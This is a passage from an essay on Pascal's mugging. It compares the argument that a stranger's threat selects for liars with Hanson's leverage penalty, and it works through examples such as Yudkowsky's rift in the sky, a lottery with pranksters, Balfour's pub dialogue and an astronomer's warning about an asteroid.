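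A commenter also objected to the reversal, citing the rule that possible revisions of a probability must average out. If a threat is evidence that the speaker will do the opposite, the commenter argued, then the absence of a threat must be evidence the other way, and every stranger who says nothing is in effect threatening you. This doesn't quite follow, because if hearing a threat raises *R*, silence must lower *R*, but silence raises *G* only if the threat would have lowered it.

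The boldest version of the selection argument holds that hearing the threat lowers *G*. Suppose one stranger in a million makes the threat, and hearing it halves *G*. A stranger's silence then raises *G* by about one part in two million. So small a change isn't absurd, because most strangers say nothing and you learn very little when one more stays silent.

On these figures, a silent stranger is about twice as likely as the mugger to kill N people unless you pay him. If you multiply that probability by 3^^^^3, you may have to give money to passers-by, which is absurd. One commenter wondered why the AI should not send everyone five dollars with the note "Here is a tribute; please don't kill a huge number of people".

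People who reject the reversal face a similar difficulty. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* estimates that being asked could raise the probability by a factor of less than 100 if you go to philosophical events, and by a factor of at most a few billion if only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick. Unless the stakes fall within that narrow margin, anyone who should pay the mugger should also pay strangers who haven't asked for anything.

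### The policy of refusing

The policy argument is meant to avoid these calculations. On this argument, you should refuse because being someone who pays attracts muggers, whether or not this one is telling the truth. A 2017 reply to *Pascal's Muggle* draws a comparison with robbers, who carry guns because people give money to robbers with guns. If people gave money to robbers with bananas, robbers would carry bananas. In the same way, people who pay when told that 3^^^^3 lives are at stake will hear such claims more often.

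The reply relies on functional decision theory, under which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone uses or predicts it. Handing over five dollars in an alley is then part of a policy, and the consequences of that policy include all the muggers who come because they expect you to follow it.

One commenter doubted that a willingness to pay would attract muggers. He thought he could announce online that he would pay and still never be mugged, because no reader would both want to exploit him and be able to reach him for less than five dollars. Someone worried only about attracting muggers could also compromise by paying until they asked for too much or came too often.

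A more serious objection is that these losses all occur in the real world. Another commenter replied that even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest outweighs them, unless you already think the claim vastly improbable. Your policy can lose you at most everything you have, and N can be larger than that however you measure it. The same exchange had taken place under *Pascal's Mugging*. One person compared a policy of paying to posting "Please Pascal-mug me!" in public, and another answered that no loss of that kind could overcome 3^^^3 multiplied by its probability.

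Some defenders therefore measure the harm of paying in lives too. In 2007 a commenter suggested that a habit of giving in to false threats would interfere with your response to a real one. If you give all your money to liars, you will have none left when the genuine mugger arrives. This is a reason to save your money for the most credible mugger, but a poor reason to refuse them all, because even someone who pays until the money runs out has some chance of paying the genuine mugger, unlike someone who always refuses.

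The 2017 reply argues that the harm from paying also extends beyond the real world, because other agents who reason as you do will reach the same decision. These include people on other worlds, the people you might be saving and the Matrix Lords themselves. For example, if the Matrix Lords had spent their industrial age mugging one another with such stories, they might never have built a Matrix.

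This puts vast numbers on both sides, but that alone doesn't make refusing better. Suppose all N people whom the mugger could kill are mugged too, and each loses five dollars by following your policy. If the mugger is honest, paying costs them 5N dollars and saves N lives. Both figures apply only if those people exist, so the improbability of their existence reduces both equally. Since a life is worth more than five dollars, refusing is better only if a general habit of paying does damage comparable to a life for each person. The story of the unbuilt Matrix would involve damage on that scale, but it is a guess about the history of a civilization nobody has observed.

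The writer also had a simpler answer, which was to keep the policy he chose before meeting any mugger, when he gave almost no weight to the chance of meeting a genuine one. Hearing the claim raises his probability that the mugger is genuine by more than strict consistency allows, which he attributes to limited computing power. But he follows the policy instead of acting on the new expected value, and so does not pay.

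Another way to refuse is to give up maximizing expected utility when choosing policies. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* proposed picking the policy with the best median result over your whole life, meaning the result you have an even chance of beating. Under this rule, the size of N can't compensate for a tiny probability. If you expect to hear only one kind of mugger's story and give it a 5% chance of being true, you refuse, because the story is false in the median life. If you expect to hear 50 different stories, each with an independent 5% chance, you pay, because there is about a 92% chance that at least one is true.

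Ignoring any probability below a fixed cut-off would have a similar effect. In October 2025, the forum post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* asked where the cut-off should be and remarked that there had been comparatively little discussion of principled thresholds. Neither the median rule nor a cut-off requires suspicion to grow with N, and following either would also mean rejecting an honest offer if its chance of success were small enough.

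## How the objection compares with Hanson's leverage penalty

Suspicion of the mugger can offset a larger N only if genuine offers become proportionally rarer as N grows. Robin Hanson's leverage penalty gives a reason to expect that they do, and this reason does not depend on anyone's honesty.

### From what people claim to what they control

Hanson's suggestion began as a two-sentence comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. Other commenters had been assuming that situations in which many people get hurt have a low prior probability. Hanson thought it more promising to assume only a low correlation between such situations and what a random person "claims to be able to effect".

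If you stress the word "claims", Hanson's remark is about testimony. Strangers' claims about vast harms are weak evidence about whether those harms will happen, perhaps because strangers have reasons to make such claims whether or not they are true. This is close to the selection argument, although Hanson mentioned neither a motive for lying nor a deliberate choice of number. If you stress "effect", the remark is about power, because hardly anyone, honest or not, can decide the fate of so many people.

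Michael Vassar, another commenter, praised the idea but restated it as a point about what one random person "can effect", leaving out what people claim, and said it was "fairly trivially provable". Yudkowsky had first thought Hanson was lowering probabilities arbitrarily whenever many people got hurt, but Vassar's remark made him look for a proof. He reasoned that if 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence, so the probability that any one of them has it must fall in proportion to their number. The point about testimony can't be proved this way, because you can't work out how often strangers lie by counting people.

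If the mugger's claim is true, both you and the mugger have improbable power. As a later commenter explained, everyone in a world could meet the same absurdly powerful being, so meeting one need not be rare. But you have a reason to pay the five dollars only if the lives depend on your choice, and very few people can be in that position.

### How N cancels

Yudkowsky named the penalty and worked it out in *Pascal's Muggle*. He counted someone as solely responsible for an event if the causal chain leading to it runs through at most ten people's decisions, so each event can have at most ten such people. He also assumed that at most ten events can be important enough to settle how a person's life turns out. At most 10 × 10 = 100 people can therefore be responsible, in this sense, for any one person's fate.

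If at most 100 people can be responsible for any one person, a world of P people has at most 100 × P such relationships. Anyone responsible for N people accounts for N of them, so at most 100 × P/N people can have that much responsibility. That is at most 100/N of the population, however large P is. LessWrong's reference page on *Pascal's Mugging* gives a simpler version, in which only one person in N can have that much responsibility.

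With a prior of 100/N, the expected number of lives at stake is at most N × 100/N = 100, whatever N the mugger names. Evidence can raise that expectation. Yudkowsky rounded the prior to 1/N and imagined evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion to one. The probability then rises to about 10^9/N, and paying saves a billion lives on average. That average would be the same for 3^^^3 lives as for 3^^^^3, because it depends only on the strength of the evidence.

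The penalty alone does not justify refusing to pay. At a probability of exactly 1/N, five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagined a customer who haggles the mugger down to a penny for saving a five-hundredth as many people. He therefore combined the penalty with a complexity prior, which further lowers the probability of the mugger's story. He also thought that combining them should make the sum of expected lives saved converge. That sum would be infinite if saving N people, N + 1 people and so on each contributed one expected life.

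Hanson commented under the 2013 post that he had not been misunderstood at all, though he doubted he had given the idea much thought in 2007. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but expected people to come up with scenarios that would upset it.

### The rift in the sky and other difficulties

Yudkowsky had already supplied one such scenario. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because you put the probability at about one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky, and you and the people in the next street see him through the gap, sitting at a keyboard, ready to press the button. You still refuse, because overcoming your prior would take something like a googol bits of evidence, more than any human experience contains. It will always be more probable that your neurons rearranged themselves by chance and produced the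 vision than that he will save a googolplex people. You can come to believe that he is a Matrix Lord, but never that he will save that many. The "Muggle" of the title is someone who reasons this way, named after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

This behaviour is less stubborn because N cancels. You hand over the five dollars once the mugger actually opens a rift in the sky, though not if he only asks you to imagine one, because strong evidence makes the expected benefit large even though you remain practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this, finding it "overly clever", and thought he would instead take the rift as a sign that something was wrong with his prior. In his view, if you gave an event a probability of 10^−100 and then saw evidence favouring it by 10^10 to one, you should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or the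 first figure was a mistake, rather than settle on 10^−90. He admitted that this breaks the rules of consistent probability, but defended it as a reasonable response for a thinker with limited computing power.

The penalty also causes problems for ordinary science. In another of Yudkowsky's scenes, a physicist discovers simple equations that exactly fit the data on dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people, if we don't destroy ourselves first. That would give people alive today enormous leverage, so her colleague says the equations must be wrong.

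Yudkowsky's reply works for smaller futures. Suppose the galaxies within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans, with that much leverage, is about 10^−68. You need about 226 bits of evidence to overcome it, and you can get them by looking around the room, since very few of the beings in such a universe would ever see what you see. But no experience is rare enough to overcome the prior for a googolplex. You could still accept the physicist's equations, but you would have to doubt that you had the leverage they seem to imply. You might conclude, for example, that most beings with experiences like yours are hallucinating.

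Vassar found a different weakness soon after Yudkowsky welcomed the idea in 2007. The mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If you could never have been a pig, adding pigs makes the threat worse without making your own position any rarer. Another commenter explained that the penalty works only if you measure the stakes in the same units you use to judge how unusual your position is. Yudkowsky's 2013 version can avoid the problem by counting nodes in a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, so that pigs count too. This seems less likely to help with an offer, raised in another discussion, of one moment of pleasure 3^^^3 times as intense as an ordinary good one, because only one person receives it and there are no others to make your position improbable.

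Wei Dai, another participant in 2007, asked about a mugger who adds that he alone has this power and that there is only one copy of you in the universe, so that the story itself specifies you as the person in control. A commenter replied that such a story takes far fewer than 10^50 bits to describe, so Solomonoff induction gives it a probability above 2^−(10^50), which is far more than 1/3^^^^3. The leverage penalty therefore does not follow from the complexity prior and has to be added to it. One way to add it is to count the bits needed to pick you out from everyone else towards the story's complexity. Picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits, which multiplies the probability by 2^(−log₂ N), or 1/N.

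Someone else in the thread pointed out that if you adopt the prior with this addition, you also have to accept the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. According to this argument, you are unlikely to be among the first few of a very large number of humans, so humanity will probably die out before there are so many. If you reject that argument, you need to explain why similar reasoning is sound when you use it to justify not paying the mugger five dollars.

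### Pranksters and winners

A lottery shows how the two ideas fit together. A commenter under the 2013 post imagined one with 3^^^3 entrants. In a smaller version, ten billion people enter and one wins. An official visits the winner to check her identity card. One entrant in a million also gets a visit from a prankster who dresses as an official and steals the card. Pranksters make 10,000 visits and the real official makes one, so if someone visits you, the odds that he is genuine are 1 to 10,000. With ten trillion entrants and the same rate of pranks, the odds would be 1 to 10 million.

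These odds fall in proportion to the number of entrants. Suspicion alone could not produce a proportional fall in the mugger's case. The odds fall because a larger lottery still has only one winner, not because pranksters are more common in it. The leverage penalty depends on this shortage of winners, while the selection argument concerns the pranksters.

| | Selection discount | Leverage penalty |
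|---|---|---|
| What it lowers | The odds that a self-interested speaker is genuine | The prior probability that N people depend on you |
| Does the speaker matter? | Yes | No |
| Growth with N | None, unless genuine muggers name larger numbers less often | In proportion to N |
| Effect of a costly demonstration | Removes much of the discount, because few fakes could manage it | Raises the probability by the strength of the evidence, while N still cancels |
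| With no mugger | Does not apply | Applies in full |

If you accept the leverage penalty, even a modest selection discount can matter. Suppose the complexity of the mugger's story reduces the expected benefit of paying to a millionth of a life before he says anything. If his words have a likelihood ratio of 100, the expected benefit rises to a ten-thousandth of a life, so paying five dollars costs $50,000 per expected life saved. If fakes are so common that the ratio is only 2, the cost is $2.5 million. This fiftyfold difference could decide whether you pay, whereas without the penalty it would be trivial beside N. A rift in the sky with a likelihood ratio of a billion would raise the expected benefit to 1,000 lives, but if the story took 200 bits instead of 20, even that evidence would be far too weak to justify paying.

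The 2017 reply that compared muggers to robbers with bananas explains the rift differently. Its writer refuses to pay before the sky opens but pays afterwards, even though he still thinks he is probably dreaming, hypnotized or insane. Before the rift, paying would encourage anyone who can tell the same story. Afterwards, the mugger has no motive to lie for five dollars, because tearing open the sky costs more than that.

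The rift makes it more credible that the mugger has great power, but it is much weaker evidence for N, which still deserves suspicion. A Matrix Lord who can save a million people can claim a googolplex as easily as anyone else, and the writer concedes that the mugger might be lying to win a bet with another Matrix Lord.

The writer calls the leverage penalty a crude hack and would replace it with two rules. The first is not to reward people for saying larger numbers. If you can check the arithmetic behind a plan to save 20,000 birds, you should care about it much more than a plan to save 2,000, but not if someone designing a pamphlet made the figure up. The second is to apply Bayes' rule properly to anything that seems to give you great leverage, which usually calls for a substantial discount, though he leaves its size open. The first rule keeps the most convincing part of the selection argument,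 because it depends on a number's source rather than its size.

### When nobody is asking for money

It makes no sense to suspect that someone has tailored a claim to your way of reasoning when the claim is about a danger that nobody chose. One LessWrong commenter observed that a natural danger is unlikely to match a weakness in your judgement by chance. You also can't refuse to deal with a hurricane as you could with a stranger.

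*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that most people admire pilots for training for emergencies they will probably never face, and don't think the pilots are falling for Pascal's mugging. The post estimates that perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, and attributes such low rates to deliberate work in design, manufacture, maintenance and operation. The selection discount does not apply to these risks, and the leverage penalty hardly affects them (for an aircraft carrying 300 people, 100/N is one in three).

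The harder cases involve vast stakes but no speaker. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted not making clear in 2007 that the problem was never only about muggers. A commenter had pointed out at the time that you can mug yourself by wondering whether some ordinary action decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people. Distrusting a speaker doesn't help when you imagined the stakes yourself, but the leverage penalty still applies. It allows small causes to have enormous effects, as with the first molecule to copy itself in the ancient seas, which Yudkowsky mentioned in the original thread. It requires only that such causes be rare among all the events that might have had such effects.

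Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves Bostrom's dialogue to a present-day pub and gives the mugger better evidence. The mugger wants a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and hands over academic papers on the future of humanity, which Pascal checks online. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at any time, about ten quadrillion people could still be born.

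The mugger then says that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also has a vaccine laboratory, which needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the probability of both is one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, he can expect to save ten lives for the price of a pint. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, which cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. At the mugger's figure of 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days, although the mugger says 200, and Pascal buys the pint.

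Pascal has checked only the size of the future. His only evidence that buying the pint would affect that future is the word of a man who wants a drink and says he left his wallet at home. Suspicion is therefore a much better defence here than it was against 3^^^^3. If Pascal's figures do not yet allow for the mugger's motive, and allowing for it divides the expected gain by another million, that gain falls from 2,000 days to about three minutes. The mugger cannot make up the difference by adding an arrow to N, because N comes from papers that Pascal can read for himself.

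The leverage penalty helps Pascal less than the adversarial-selection objection does. For ten quadrillion people, 100/N is one in 100 trillion. Pascal's estimate of one in a quadrillion is already ten times lower, so he can accept the penalty in full and still have to buy the drink.

After getting his pint, the mugger tells Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because anything he does might affect the future of humanity. Driving to one grocery shop takes him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story in favour of going there, in which the shop's calming blue packaging might stop some future leader from making a rash decision. The mugger agrees that such stories exist for every action, but denies that they are all equally probable. Pascal can now make up these stories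 himself, so he has nobody to distrust. The leverage penalty limits how likely each story can be, but it doesn't make the stories for and against an action cancel out.

### Honest warnings

Real warnings of disaster often come with a request for money. The people who issue them gain if you believe them, and they choose which figures to put in the appeal. If that were enough reason to discount a warning heavily, you would have to do the same to an honest astronomer's warning about a dangerous asteroid if it came with a request for a better telescope.

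But a motive alone does not distinguish honest speakers from dishonest ones, and an astronomer, unlike a Matrix Lord, has an obvious use for the money. If astronomers who have found an asteroid ask for funds as readily as frauds do, an astronomer's request gives you no reason to lower the odds that she is honest. The number of people she says are in danger also gives you no reason to lower those odds if she calculated it from the asteroid's size and speed, because she did not choose it for its effect on you.

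Independent evidence can also overcome suspicion. If you discount the astronomer's word fiftyfold, and an independent observatory then makes an observation that is fifty times more likely if she is right than if she is wrong, the original odds are restored. The danger is dismissing the new evidence for the same reason as the old. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky also counted as Muggles people who accept a low starting probability, such as one in a million, without question and then explain away everything that might raise it. Someone who reasons this way about their own work might conclude that they are one of many deluded people who think they are important, and that any reply they can think of is part of the same delusion.

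Yudkowsky also complained that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not its chance of success was small. People could misuse the selection discount in a similar way, by dismissing anyone who cites a large number and asks for money. The discount should apply only to claims you have to take on trust. Even then, it will put some honest people at a disadvantage, because someone who has good reason to fear a disaster but can't show it will sound much like someone who made it up.
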